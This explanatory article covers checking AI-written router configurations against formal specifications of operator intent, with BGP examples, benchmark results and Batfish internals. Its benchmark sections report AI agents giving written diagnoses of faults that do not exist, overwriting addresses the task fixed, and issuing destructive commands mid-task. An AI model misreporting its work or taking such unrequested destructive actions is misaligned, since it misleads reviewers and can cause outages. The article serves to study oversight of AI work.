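# Checking Machine-Generated Network Configurations Against Formal Specifications of Operator Intent

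## What does it mean for a network configuration to match what the operator intended?

A network configuration is the set of text files that control how each router and firewall in a network exchanges routes and handles traffic. Engineers write these files by hand or generate them from templates, and language models now write them too. Network verification uses mathematical tools to check, usually before anyone installs the files, whether the resulting network has a stated property, for example that nobody on the internet can reach the payroll servers. The check compares the configuration with a written specification, but it does not establish whether that specification captures what the operator wanted.

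Configuration mistakes are a leading cause of network failures. *Config2Spec* (2021), an article from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, cites a study at Alibaba in which 56% of incidents came from operators updating configurations.

### From text files to moving packets

When a packet arrives, a router looks up the packet's destination address in a forwarding table and either sends the packet over the link listed there or drops it. The forwarding tables, and the forwarding of packets by them, make up the data plane. Routers compute these tables by exchanging messages under routing protocols, which, together with the operator's policies, make up the control plane. The operator therefore controls forwarding indirectly, through a configuration that steers the control plane as it produces the data plane.

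How a network forwards packets depends on its configuration files, its current topology and the information that neighbouring devices send, as Fogel, Fung and colleagues note in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*. Much of the last two is outside the operator's control, chiefly link failures and the routes that outside networks announce. These uncontrolled factors make up the environment, and the same configuration can forward packets correctly in one environment and wrongly in another.

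Inside an organisation, a common routing protocol is OSPF. The operator gives each link a cost, and the routers compute the cheapest path to every destination:

```
interface GigabitEthernet0/1
 ip ospf cost 10
```

Suppose this link connects router R1 directly to router R3, and the links R1–R2 and R2–R3 cost 2 each. Traffic from R1 to R3 then goes through R2, at a total cost of 4.

Routers use BGP to exchange routes between organisations, and BGP gives policy priority over distance. The standard *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) defines a route as a set of destinations paired with the attributes of a path to them. The destinations form a prefix, a block of addresses that share their opening bits. For example, 203.0.113.0/24 covers the 256 addresses that share those first 24 bits. A router with several routes to one prefix takes the one with the highest local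 preference, a number the operator assigns. It breaks ties by taking the route that crosses the fewest networks, then by applying a list of further tie-breakers. It advertises to its neighbours only the route it uses itself.

Because of that last rule, one router's choice depends on the choices of others. Beckett, Gupta and colleagues work through a small case in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification*. The first router connects to an outside network N1, the second connects to outside networks N2 and N3, and the two routers exchange routes. The first router prefers N2, then N1, then N3, while the second prefers N3, then N2, then N1. If only N1 and N2 announce a destination, both routers send traffic out through N2. If N3 also announces it, the second router switches to N3 and stops advertising N2, so the first router has to fall back on N1.

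A stable state is a set of route choices in which no router would switch to a different route. Some networks have more than one stable state and some have none, which can make it hard to predict forwarding from the configuration files.

### A network with three routers

A very small network can show most of what matters about configurations. This one is adapted from an example used to explain the verifier in *LIGHTYEAR* (Tang, Beckett and colleagues, 2022). Router R1 connects to provider A, R2 to provider B and R3 to a customer. Each router is linked to the other two. Each pair also exchanges BGP routes directly, because a router does not normally pass a route from one internal neighbour on to another.

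The operator wants both providers to be able to reach the customer. It also wants a no-transit policy, meaning that its network does not carry traffic between A and B, because that traffic would fill its links with other companies' packets. Packets travel in the opposite direction to routes, so if R2 announced A's routes to B, B could send packets for A into R2 and across the operator's network. To prevent this, R2 should not announce those routes to B.

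To do so, R1 attaches a community, a tag that later rules can match on, to each route it receives from A:

```
route-map FROM-A permit 10
 set community 100:1 additive
```

A route map is an ordered list of rules that accepts, rejects or alters route announcements, and the first matching rule decides. This one has a single rule with no conditions, so it matches every route. R2 then applies a second route map to whatever it is about to announce to B:

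```
ip community-list standard VIA-A permit 100:1

route-map TO-B deny 10
 match community VIA-A
route-map TO-B permit 20
```

Rule 10 rejects any route tagged 100:1, and rule 20 accepts the rest. If the two numbers were swapped, the rule that accepts everything would come first and the rejection would never apply. In the other direction, R2 tags routes from B with 100:2, and R1 does not export routes with that tag to A. The customer's routes carry neither tag, so both providers receive them.

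The scheme also needs every other route map in the network to preserve the tags, a condition that Tang and colleagues call subtle and easily missed. On Cisco routers, a "set community" line without "additive" overwrites existing tags, so an unrelated labelling rule at R2 could erase 100:1. By default, Cisco routers also strip communities from the routes they advertise, as O'Reilly's command reference *8-28. neighbor send-community* explains, so the operator has to enable sending them for each neighbour. If R1 lacks that line for R2, A's routes arrive at R2 without the tag, the filter doesn't match them, and R2 announces them to B, even though every line present in both routers' files is correct.

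Route maps act on announcements. Access control lists (ACLs) act on packets, again with the first matching rule deciding:

```
access-list 101 deny tcp any 203.0.113.0 0.0.0.255 eq 22
access-list 101 permit ip any any
```

This list, applied on R3's link towards the customer, blocks remote logins (port 22) to the customer's addresses and permits everything else. A new rule's effect depends on its position relative to each rule it overlaps with. *Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent* (Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues, 2025) reports ACLs with hundreds of overlaps in a large cloud.

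### Intent, specification, configuration

The intent is what the operator wants the network to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. In the example, it includes not carrying other companies' traffic, and no doubt many things the operator has never thought about. A specification is a precise, machine-checkable statement of part of the intent, such as "R2 never announces to B a route that came from A". The configuration is the route maps, ACLs and other lines on the three routers.

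Published usage is looser than this. APNIC's article equates two of the terms in the phrase "An operator's intent, or more formally a specification". *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), a research group's attempt to settle the vocabulary, defines intent as goals and outcomes, stated without saying how to achieve them. Under that definition, steering traffic from one region away from another is intent, while "Deny traffic to prefix P1 unless it is traffic from prefix P2" is only an access rule. Another of their examples of intent is path protection for certain services at all times, and they concede that it may not be clear how to accommodate this precisely. Intent can therefore be too vague to serve as a specification, which a program must be able to evaluate as true or false.

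A configuration can therefore go wrong in two ways. It can violate the specification, as when R1 lacks the line that sends communities, and verifiers are designed to catch this kind of error. It can also satisfy the specification and still not be what the operator wanted.

The second kind of failure is easy to produce. If the specification contained only the no-transit policy, a configuration in which all three routers reject every route would satisfy it, which is why the example also requires that both providers can reach the customer. That requirement is still incomplete, because R3 could meet it without announcing any routes to the customer, who might then have no route for sending a reply. Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, set GPT-4 a similar task and covered this case by asking that the providers reach the customer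 "and vice versa".

The rule about tags also concerns route announcements, whereas the operator cares about traffic. B could configure its router to send packets for A to R2 without receiving an announcement. R2 has a route to A, so it would forward the packets unless an ACL blocked them.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Network Verification via Localized Subspecification*, give an example of a configuration that blocks more than it should. The policy forbids advertising private addresses within 10.0.0.0/16 to the outside. Two different filters pass verification. One blocks exactly that range, while the other blocks 10.0.0.0/8, which is 256 times larger, and so suppresses legitimate routes as well.

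A configuration matches the operator's intent if it satisfies the specification and the operator would accept any configuration that does. A verifier can establish the first condition, at least for its model of the network. No program can establish the second in the same way, because part of the intent exists only in someone's head. A good specification may not even exist. In *Config2Spec*, the research behind APNIC's article, Birkner, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues observe that operators are reluctant to write formal specifications and often do not know what theirs would be.

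### The usual properties

In practice, specifications use a fairly small set of property types. Beckett, Gupta and colleagues show how to express all of the following in logic.

| Property | What it requires | Example in the three-router network |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Packets from given sources arrive at a given destination | Packets that enter from A for the customer's addresses arrive at the customer |
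| Isolation | Packets from given sources never arrive there | No packet that enters from A leaves towards B |
| Waypointing | Packets pass through given devices on the way | Packets from A to the customer pass through a firewall beside R3 |
| Load balancing | Shares of traffic stay within a set distance of each other | The loads on links R1–R3 and R2–R3 differ by at most 10 percentage points |
| Path preference | A less preferred path carries traffic only when a better one is unavailable | R3 uses provider B for a destination only when A offers no route to it |

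Each of these takes more care to write than the table suggests. In *Putting network verification to good use*, Beckett and Mahajan describe a typical reachability query, *reachable(s, d, h)*, which is true if all packets that start at an interface in the set *s*, with header values in the set *h*, can reach at least one interface in the set *d*. Using such queries to state that every web server in a data centre can reach every database takes a page of code with nested loops. The engineer has to find the interfaces that connect to each kind of server, and then the right headers for each pair of interfaces. Using the whole address range of each application would be a mistake, because some of those addresses are unused and it doesn't matter if packets to them are dropped.

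A specification must also state the environments in which the property should hold. "The providers can reach the customer" might mean in the network's current state, after any single link failure, or regardless of which routes A and B announce. Only the operator can decide which of these to require, and the decision depends on money as much as engineering.

### Why changes are hard to review

Operators usually guard against a bad change by having a second engineer review it. APNIC's *How to* (2021) describes one operator where an engineer makes the edit, opens a request on the code-hosting site GitHub, waits for colleagues to review it and merges it, and automation then installs it on the switches. Nothing tested the change before it went live. Larger organisations add more steps. Conference slides from Cisco (2025) describe a typical process that includes manual review by peers and other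 teams, approval by an advisory board and laboratory tests, and takes more than three weeks. (Cisco sells networking products, so it has some interest in making current practice look slow.) Reviewers probably also vary in how carefully they check changes. TechTarget's *What is network management?* says teams are likely to give routine changes, such as ACL edits, only a cursory look.

Configuration files are hard to review even carefully because, according to Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, they tend to run to thousands of lines of low-level directives. Arguably a bigger problem is that the meaning of a line often depends on a different device. Fogel and colleagues describe a case based on a large university's network. One router connected directly to a private network and advertised it. To keep outsiders away from that network, the operators gave another router a rule to discard packets for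 it, and that router advertised the discard rule as a route. A third router received both advertisements at equal cost and split its traffic between them, so some connections worked and others failed. The same network had a prefix missing from one router's list, which did no harm until a different router or link failed. An error like that can remain in the files long after the change was reviewed.

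Nor does the size of an edit say much about its effect. On 22 January 2026 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare removed some obsolete announcements from a router in Miami. Herdes and Strickx (2026), in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026*, print the whole change, which consists of nine deletions of the same line. In simplified form, each affected rule looked like this:

```
from {
    prefix-list 6-BOG04-SITE-LOCAL;    (deleted)
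    route-type internal;
}
then accept;
```

Deleting a condition from a rule makes it match more routes. The remaining rule accepted every "internal" route, which on that router's software means any route learned over BGP from another of the company's own routers. As a result, Cloudflare announced routes from some of its peers, including Meta, to its providers and other peers in Miami. For 25 minutes, traffic that should have gone elsewhere flowed into Miami and congested links, and at the peak the router's filters were discarding about 12 gigabits per second. This is the kind of no-transit violation that the three-router network guards against. Cloudflare plans, among other fixes, to use BGP communities to reject such routes on export.

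Some reviewers check predicted behaviour instead of configuration text. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers at a large cloud provider simulate the network before and after a change, group traffic flows that follow identical paths, and inspect every group whose path differs. The list can contain anywhere from a few tens of groups to more than 10,000, and an experienced engineer can audit only tens a day. At 50 a day, 10,000 groups would take 200 working days, so engineers sometimes check only a sample. An expected change that failed to happen is harder to spot than an unwanted one because it doesn't appear in the list.

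Xu and colleagues describe a change with an easily stated purpose, which was to move some traffic off a path through a certain region. The first attempt had no effect because routers in that region gave the old route a high local preference, which the engineers making the change did not know. The second moved the traffic, but a typo diverted other traffic as well. The third attempt corrected the typo but exposed an old error in link costs that sent the traffic back through the region by another path. This problem had been visible in the second attempt, but the engineers had missed it among the other differences. The fourth attempt worked, after three weeks.

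These were experienced people checking their own organisation's work. When AI agents propose the changes, there may be many more to check. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of such agents, says the human reviewer should receive the proposed change, its preconditions, the required checks, a plan for staged rollout, the triggers for undoing it and pointers to the evidence. The survey adds that this information does not by itself make the approval sound.

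Scalable oversight is the field of AI safety that studies how to supervise AI work that people cannot easily or fully judge unaided. Its methods help the human supervisor, for instance by using other AI systems or automatic checkers. Network configuration is relevant because a language model can take minutes to draft a change that takes engineers weeks to check, and a configuration, unlike an essay or a business plan, has a meaning exact enough for a program to test.

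## How often do language models write correct configurations?

In tests published in 2026, the best model's share of fully correct answers ranged from about 25% in one benchmark (a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method) to about 85% in another. Differences in the networks, the number of attempts and the definition of "correct" probably account for much of the gap, though the models also differed.

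Older figures need even more care. *Can LLMs facilitate network configuration?* (Ferlin-Reiter, 2025) describes a test from NetConfEval, a 2024 benchmark. The NetConfEval researchers took 3,200 requirements for a network of 33 routers, turned each into an English sentence with a fixed template, and had models translate the sentences back into a structured format. GPT-4-Turbo scored 100% when it translated 20 requirements at a time. But the task takes no knowledge of routers, because "Traffic from s1 to h1 should travel across s2" simply becomes an entry under "waypoint". Another NetConfEval task does involve writing device configurations, and GPT-4 made many errors when Mondal, Tang and colleagues tested it on that kind of work in 2023.

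### Repairing a broken network

*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, April 2026) presents Cornetto, a benchmark of 231 repair tasks on networks of 20 to 754 routers. Operators keep their configurations private, so the researchers generate a working configuration for each network, using layouts from a public collection of real networks. They then use Batfish, which computes forwarding from configuration files, to list the working network's properties, for example that router A can reach a certain prefix or that its traffic goes through router C. This list averages 12,700 entries and serves as the specification.

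Next they insert one to eight faults, drawn from 27 types. One type turns a "permit" in a route map into "deny", another gives an OSPF link an extreme cost, and another removes the filter on routes announced to an outside network. The model receives the network's layout, the broken files and the list of properties that now fail. It has one attempt to diagnose the problem and propose edits. An average task has 16,100 lines of configuration, and the faults alter fewer than one in 200 of them.

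To score the edits, the researchers count the broken properties that the edits restore (F), the broken properties that stay broken (U), and the regressions (R), which are properties that held before the edits and fail after them:

```
fix score       = F / (F + U + R)
regression rate = R / (F + U + R)
```

Suppose a working network has 40 properties and a fault breaks 8 of them. The model's edits restore 6 of the 8 but break 2 others. Both scores use as their denominator the 10 properties that the fault or the edits broke, so the fix score is 6/10, or 60%, and the regression rate is 2/10, or 20%. The regression rate is higher than the share of healthy properties that the edits broke, which is 2 of 32. A task counts as fully repaired only if the fix score is 100%, which also rules out any regression.

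| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 37.2% | 5.4% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |

The other two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS-20B, had fix scores below 5%. GPT-OSS-20B also had the lowest regression rate of all nine models, at 2.0%, but this is not evidence of skill, because a model that changes nothing scores zero on both measures.

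GPT-5.2 has the highest fix score, but its regression rate is more than twice that of Claude 4.5 Opus. The shares of tasks the two models fully repaired differ by only 1.2 percentage points, or about three of 231 tasks, so GPT-5.2's lead in fix score comes mostly from partial repairs. A partial repair may be worth having during an outage, but an operator whose network mostly works would probably care more about regressions. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the fix score rose by 12 points, but the regression rate also rose.

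Most models did better when given the whole network's configuration than when given only the files that contained faults. This fits the earlier observation that the meaning of a line often depends on another device.

Cornetto's specification is too weak because it covers only one environment, so a repair can get a full score and still fail when a link goes down. It is also too strong because it includes everything the working network happened to do, whether or not the operator wanted it, so a repair that restores service over a different path can count as a regression.

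### Configuring a network from a request

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents can carry out requests written in ordinary language. An agent is a language model that works in steps, reading the result of each command before choosing the next. The agent operates a small emulated network that runs real vendors' router software. It can read and change configurations, run diagnostic commands such as "ping", wait, and submit. After it submits, or after 20 turns, a program runs a set of hidden tests on the network.

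The 96 task templates come from vendor manuals, public tutorials and community lab exercises. Liu and colleagues made five versions of each, changing details such as addresses and router names, for a total of 480 tasks. They ran four models on every task, both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. This gave 3,840 runs.

| Model | Thinking | Average share of tests passed | Tasks with every test passed | Text similarity to reference |
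|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | off | 33.7% | 4.6% | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 45.7% | 9.4% | 0.582 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 65.6% | 23.3% | 0.684 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 72.8% | 42.1% | 0.682 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | off | 91.4% | 65.6% | 0.759 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | on | 93.3% | 79.4% | 0.739 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | off | 96.1% | 85.2% | 0.796 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | on | 86.2% | 73.8% | 0.692 |

Partial scores overstate how often models write correct configurations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash without thinking passed 91% of the tests on average but got only 66% of the tasks entirely right. In the three-router network, a configuration that let both providers reach the customer but also carried traffic between them would pass two of the three tests, but an operator would still consider it wrong.

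The agents also differ in how well they judge their own work, so an agent's report that it has finished can be good evidence of a correct network or close to none, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro without thinking submitted a correct network in 73.1% of runs and an incorrect one in 3.3%, so about 96% of its submissions were correct. (In a further 12% of runs, its network passed every test but the agent ran out of turns before submitting.) Slightly under half of the submissions from Qwen3-32B with thinking were correct.

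Even the 85% figure may be too high. The tests check for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly forbids something, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass every test and still leak routes.

A similar experiment gave much lower numbers. In *NetAgentBench*, Twabi, Ding and Kondo (2026) ran GPT-5 as an agent 75 times over five tasks on small emulated networks, with up to 100 turns per run. The final network had every required property in 24% of runs. The rate was 60% on the easiest task, which used RIP (an old and simple routing protocol), 13% on the two OSPF tasks, and 17% on the two BGP tasks. GPT-5 is older than DeepSeek-V4, which may explain part of the difference, but with only five tasks, a single difficult one can greatly change the overall rate.

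The smallest of these tests produced the best result. In October 2026, Politis gave three free chatbots one short prompt and a diagram of six Cisco routers (*An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations*, 2026). The routers are split evenly between two organisations, with OSPF inside each and BGP between them. Politis pasted each chatbot's commands into emulated routers and counted how many of the expected prefixes appeared in each routing table, excluding those on directly connected links. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3, got all six routers right. Gemini 3 Flash got the two border routers right, but the other four had only a third of their expected prefixes. Le Chat, running Mistral Medium 3, produced one in six of the expected prefixes on every router.

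This result shows that GPT-5.3 can do such a task, but it is very little evidence of how often, because a model that succeeds half the time would also look perfect in half of all single attempts. The six routers aren't separate trials, since one omission, repeated on the two border routers, explains all four of Gemini's failures. The network is a variant of a published exercise, so similar answers may have been in the training data. The score doesn't measure whether a configuration adds unwanted routes, so it would miss a leak like Cloudflare's in Miami.

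In Gemini's configuration, the border routers advertised their organisation's internal routes to the other side over BGP, but did not pass the routes they learned over BGP into OSPF, so the inner routers had no routes to the other organisation's networks. The prompt specifies which protocol to run where, but not that every router should be able to reach every network. An engineer would probably assume that requirement, whereas a verifier given only the written request would have found no violation.

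### What the errors look like

Liu and colleagues sort the failures in their runs into four types. They give examples of each but no counts, so it's unclear which type is most common.

Some agents lack the necessary knowledge. One agent, asked to combine several routes into one announcement in RIP, used a workaround from BGP and OSPF instead of RIP's own command. Other agents keep checking without making progress. One repeatedly looked at BGP summaries and never finished setting up the neighbours. Others give up. In one run, the agent's first message was malformed, and in its second it submitted the network unchanged. Giving up is largely why DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse with thinking on. In 7.9% of those runs, it submitted without having tried to configure anything, typically after sending several actions at once and getting an error message.

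In the remaining type, which is the most relevant to verification, the agent changes a value that the task had fixed, such as an address, a prefix or a network number. One task was to connect distant sites as if they shared a local network, using link addresses beginning with 192.168. The agent used its own addresses beginning with 10 instead. The resulting configuration was internally consistent, but it failed the tests that looked for the specified addresses. Liu and colleagues suspect that such agents fall back on patterns familiar from their training data.

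A reviewer could easily miss a mistake like this, because the files would be consistent and a ping between two renumbered routers could well succeed. But on a live network, firewalls, monitoring systems and other organisations' routers would still refer to the old addresses. A specification catches the error only if it names the addresses or includes a property that depends on them. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a check to the software around the agent to block any action that overwrites an address given in the task. This check would be simple to build because it needs no model of how the network behaves.

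Cornetto shows that models also miss faults. As the number of faults in a task rises, models find a smaller share of them, although what they do report becomes slightly more accurate. Protogeros and colleagues observe that models often stop at a partial diagnosis. Some answers also diagnosed faults well but made poor edits to fix them.

Agents can also do damage while they work. Twabi and colleagues recorded a "meltdown" whenever a run showed one of five warning signs, such as the same command four times in a row or three destructive commands among five. GPT-5 had the most, in 38.7% of runs, partly because it attempted more. Llama 3.3 had the fewest, but it averaged under four turns per run and rarely completed anything. A destructive command does no harm in an emulator if the agent later undoes it, but on a live network it may cause an outage. *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025)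 therefore checks safety after every step as well as at the end. The failures it lists include an agent that broke working connections by assigning wrong addresses, and one that gave an interface its address before switching the interface on.

### Why the scores differ so much

Network size is the most obvious reason. Cornetto's networks average 86 routers, compared with six in Politis's test. NetArena's routing task is even smaller. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) describes it as a single router joining three groups of two computers, and reports that between 8% and 17% of sampled episodes were trivial to solve. In Cornetto, scores fall steadily as the configurations get longer.

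The number of attempts also affects the results. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, reran Cornetto's 231 tasks with models working as agents. The agents could open files, make edits and revise them over 30 steps, initially without a verifier. GPT-5 mini's fix score rose from 33.9% to 45.2%, and its regression rate fell from 13.3% to 4.4%. The cost per task rose from about 2 cents to 9. For the smaller open models, the fix score rose as much as sevenfold, from a very low base. A good part of the difficulty Cornetto first measured therefore came from having to get everything right in one reply. However, the agents' written diagnoses got worse because they reported more nonexistent faults, so a reviewer who relied on them would be misled more often.

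Repair also differs from writing a new configuration. A model repairing a network has to find a few bad lines among thousands without changing the rest of the network's behaviour, which Cornetto checks against thousands of properties. A model writing a configuration from a request has less existing behaviour to preserve, and NetConfArena checks the result against a short list of tests derived from the request. None of these benchmarks includes both kinds of task on the same networks, so it's hard to say how much of the gap this difference explains.

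Then there is the choice of measure. Some earlier benchmarks compared a model's text with a reference answer, which is cheap but can mislead in both directions. Politis gives the example of a router with four interfaces that should all run OSPF. One line is enough:

```
network 195.251.0.0 0.0.255.255 area 0
```

Four separate lines, each giving the exact address of one interface, have the same effect as the other version, but a standard measure of text similarity scores the two at about 0.55, where 1 means identical. Giving a high score to a broken configuration is a worse error. Cornetto's broken configurations share more than 99% of their lines with the working ones on average, and one of them violates half of the network's properties. In NetConfArena, turning on thinking made DeepSeek-V4-Flash's text slightly less similar to the reference, but the share of tasks it passed rose by 14 percentage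 points.

Some differences in scores are due to chance. If a model's true success rate is p, the standard error of its score on N independent tasks is √(p(1−p)/N). For a rate of 50%, this is about 4 percentage points with 150 tasks and 1 point with 2,000. In NetArena, Zhou and colleagues generate new tasks automatically so that they can use thousands. An agent built on GPT-4o looked about as safe as one built on Qwen2.5-72B on 150 tasks about access rules between software services, but was noticeably less safe on 2,000. The agents were correct only 24% of the time on average across NetArena's three kinds of task, though both models date from 2024.

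### Newer models

Published tests lag behind model releases. DeepSeek-V4, the newest model in any of the configuration results above, was released as a preview in April 2026. *Config But Verify! ReGeNet* (November 2026) still evaluates configuration writing with GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini. None of these benchmarks includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, which may well score higher.

*RoutingBench* (Ding, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests a related skill, predicting the path that traffic would take before and after a configuration change. GPT-5.4, working as an agent that looked up only the lines it needed, was right 99.5% of the time on networks of up to 50,000 routers. Batfish ran out of memory on networks that large, so the researchers used configurations whose effects they could derive themselves, and these may be easier. When a network spanned two data centres, or several changes interacted,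 accuracy fell from over 90% with dozens of routers to somewhat over 70% with thousands. Size alone may therefore be less of an obstacle for an agent that can search than it was for the single-attempt models in Cornetto, while interacting rules remain difficult.

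## How does a verifier decide whether a configuration meets a specification?

Verifiers use two main methods. Batfish, the tool that supplied Cornetto's lists of properties, simulates the routing protocols in one environment and then checks the resulting forwarding tables. Minesweeper, Beckett and colleagues' verifier, describes the stable states of all environments in a single logical formula. A solver then searches for a state that violates the specification.

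Both methods start from the same picture of routing, which Zhang, Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues (2026), in *CB-VER*, set out compactly. Take one destination. Each router v starts with a route init(v), which it originates itself or imports from an outside network, or with no route at all. The function f(u,v) gives what remains of a route after u's export rules and v's import rules have altered or rejected it. The operator ⊕ picks the better of two routes. A state is stable if the route r(v) that each router has selected satisfies

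```
r(v) = init(v) ⊕ f(u,v)(r(u)) ⊕ f(w,v)(r(w)) ⊕ ...
```

with one term for each neighbour u, w and so on. A simulator fills in the initial routes and recomputes the right-hand side until nothing changes. A solver treats the selected routes as unknowns in a system of equations, and it can treat the outside announcements and the link failures as unknowns too.

### Simulating one environment

*Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes how Batfish works in four stages. Batfish first parses each device's file into a common format, so that a Cisco route map and a Juniper one become the same kind of data structure. It then computes the data plane for one environment that the user supplies. Next, it checks a property of that data plane. If the property fails, Batfish reports an example packet and the routes and ACL lines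 that the packet encountered.

Suppose in the three-router network that provider A announces 198.51.100.0/24, B announces nothing and every link is up. R1 accepts the route, attaches the tag 100:1, selects the route because it has no other, and passes it to R2 and R3. R2 selects it too, but R2's route map towards B rejects it because of the tag. R3 announces it to the customer. In the next round no router learns anything new, so the simulation stops. R2 has announced nothing to B, so the rule against passing A's routes to B holds in this environment.

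The original Batfish computed routes in Datalog, a language in which the programmer writes facts and rules, and an engine applies the rules until no new facts appear. In the version Fogel and colleagues published, the fact `OspfCost(n1, int1_2, 1)` records that a link has an OSPF cost of 1, and a rule defines the best OSPF route as the one with the lowest total cost. Datalog made the prototype easier to build. It also let users trace a wrong forwarding entry back to the configuration, because the engine recorded which facts each new fact was derived from.

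The developers dropped Datalog because it proved impractical for large networks. Some features of route maps, such as regular expressions and arithmetic, were awkward or impossible to express. The developers also could not control the order in which the engine computed routes. BGP's choices can depend on OSPF's path costs, so it makes sense to finish OSPF first, but the engine might compute BGP routes early and then have to redo them. It also kept every discarded route in memory.

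Order also matters because some networks settle only if their routers don't all act at once. Brown and colleagues give the example of two border routers that both receive a route to 10.0.0.0/8 from outside, where each prefers a route through the other. In a simulation that runs them in lockstep, both announce their outside routes, and each switches to the route through the other. Each then withdraws its announcement because it no longer uses the route it announced. Both fall back on their outside routes, and the cycle repeats. On a real network, one router would almost certainly get ahead of the other, and the cycle would end.

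The current version of Batfish is written in ordinary Java. It avoids this problem by giving neighbouring routers different colours and letting routers of only one colour exchange routes at a time. It also breaks ties by order of arrival, as routers do. Repeated runs therefore give the same answer, although a real network of this kind could settle in more than one stable state. On a campus network with 75 devices, the new code computed the data plane 1,500 times faster than the Datalog version. The largest network that Brown and colleagues tested has 2,735 devices and 8.7 million lines of configuration, and computing its data plane took 200 seconds on a laptop. *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) still describes Batfish as state of the art.

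### Checking every packet at once

Even in one environment, a network may receive packets with any of about 2 × 10³¹ combinations of addresses, ports and protocol number, since these fields take up 104 bits of the header. Batfish works with whole sets of packets instead of trying each combination separately. It stores each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compact flow chart of yes-or-no tests on the header's bits.

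Imagine addresses of only three bits, and the set of addresses that begin with 10, namely 100 and 101. A full decision tree would test all three bits and have eight leaves. A BDD shrinks the tree in two ways. Where two branches lead to identical subtrees, it keeps one copy, and where both answers to a test lead to the same place, it drops the test. The third bit makes no difference here, so its tests disappear. So does the test of the second bit for addresses that begin with 0:

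```
bit 1 = 0  →  not in the set
bit 1 = 1  →  bit 2 = 0  →  in the set
              bit 2 = 1  →  not in the set
```

The reduction in size is much larger for real headers. The ACL on R3 blocks remote logins to 203.0.113.0/24 by matching 24 bits of the destination address, 16 bits of the port and 8 bits of the protocol number. The BDD needs 48 tests, whereas a full tree over the same three fields would have 2⁵⁶ leaves. For a fixed order of the bits, equal sets always produce the same diagram, so sets are quick to compare. Programs can also compute the union or intersection of two BDDs efficiently. A bad order can make the diagrams far bigger. Batfish puts the destination address first because filters test it most often.

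Batfish models packet forwarding as a graph whose nodes are forwarding tables and ACLs, and labels each edge with the set of packets that can cross it. To find which packets from provider A reach the customer, Batfish starts with the set of all packets at R1's link to A and pushes it along every edge, keeping only the packets in the edge's label. Where several edges reach the same node, it takes the union of their sets. It repeats this until no set grows. R1's table sends packets for 203.0.113.0/24 to R3, R3's ACL removes those for port 22, and the rest reach the customer.

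A user who asked whether *all* packets from A for those addresses arrive would therefore get a counterexample, a login attempt that the operator blocked on purpose. Brown and colleagues often saw such violations, including packets with forged source addresses that a switch had correctly dropped. A long list of these can hide a real fault. By default, Batfish now limits its searches to places and addresses where traffic is likely to start and end. It also shows a packet that gets through next to the one that doesn't, for comparison.

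The packet analysis also shows the difference, noted earlier, between announcements and traffic. If the user starts with all packets arriving from B, those for 198.51.100.0/24 still reach A. The isolation property from B to A therefore fails, even though the rule about announcements holds in the same environment.

On the campus network, this stage ran 12 times faster with BDDs than with the solver Batfish had used before. The number of bits to test hardly depends on network size. Across 11 real networks, Batfish needed at most six bits beyond the 261 it always uses. On the largest network, it took 53 milliseconds to find which sources could reach a given destination.

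### A leak that the simulation misses

Now suppose R1's route map for routes from A contains a mistake:

```
ip prefix-list UP-TO-24 permit 0.0.0.0/0 le 24

route-map FROM-A permit 10
 match ip address prefix-list UP-TO-24
 set community 100:1 additive
route-map FROM-A permit 20
```

Rule 10 tags every route with a prefix length of 24 or less. Rule 20 accepts longer prefixes without tagging them. Perhaps the author wanted to reject long prefixes, as many networks do, and typed "permit" instead of "deny".

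If the user again simulates an announcement of 198.51.100.0/24, the check passes as before. But if A announces 198.51.100.0/25, rule 10 doesn't match and rule 20 lets the route in without a tag. R2's filter finds no tag, so R2 announces the route to B, which is the leak the operator wanted to prevent. Batfish would report the leak if the user simulated a /25, but the user has to think of testing one.

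Trying every environment soon becomes impractical. Consider a somewhat larger network with 20 links, of which at most two fail at the same time. The number of cases is

```
1 (no failure) + 20 (one failure) + (20 × 19) / 2 (two failures) = 211
```

At one second each, these simulations take under four minutes. Announcements from outside the network add far more. For a single destination address, each of two providers could announce nothing, or a prefix of any length from 0 to 32 that contains the address. Each provider therefore has 34 options, and the pair has 1,156 combinations. Checking every combination under each of the failures brings the total to 243,916 simulations, which take nearly three days. If the route maps also test for ten communities, any of which may be present on an announcement, the total rises to about 241 billion simulations, which take more than 7,000 years. This total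 leaves out the other attributes of a route and all other destinations.

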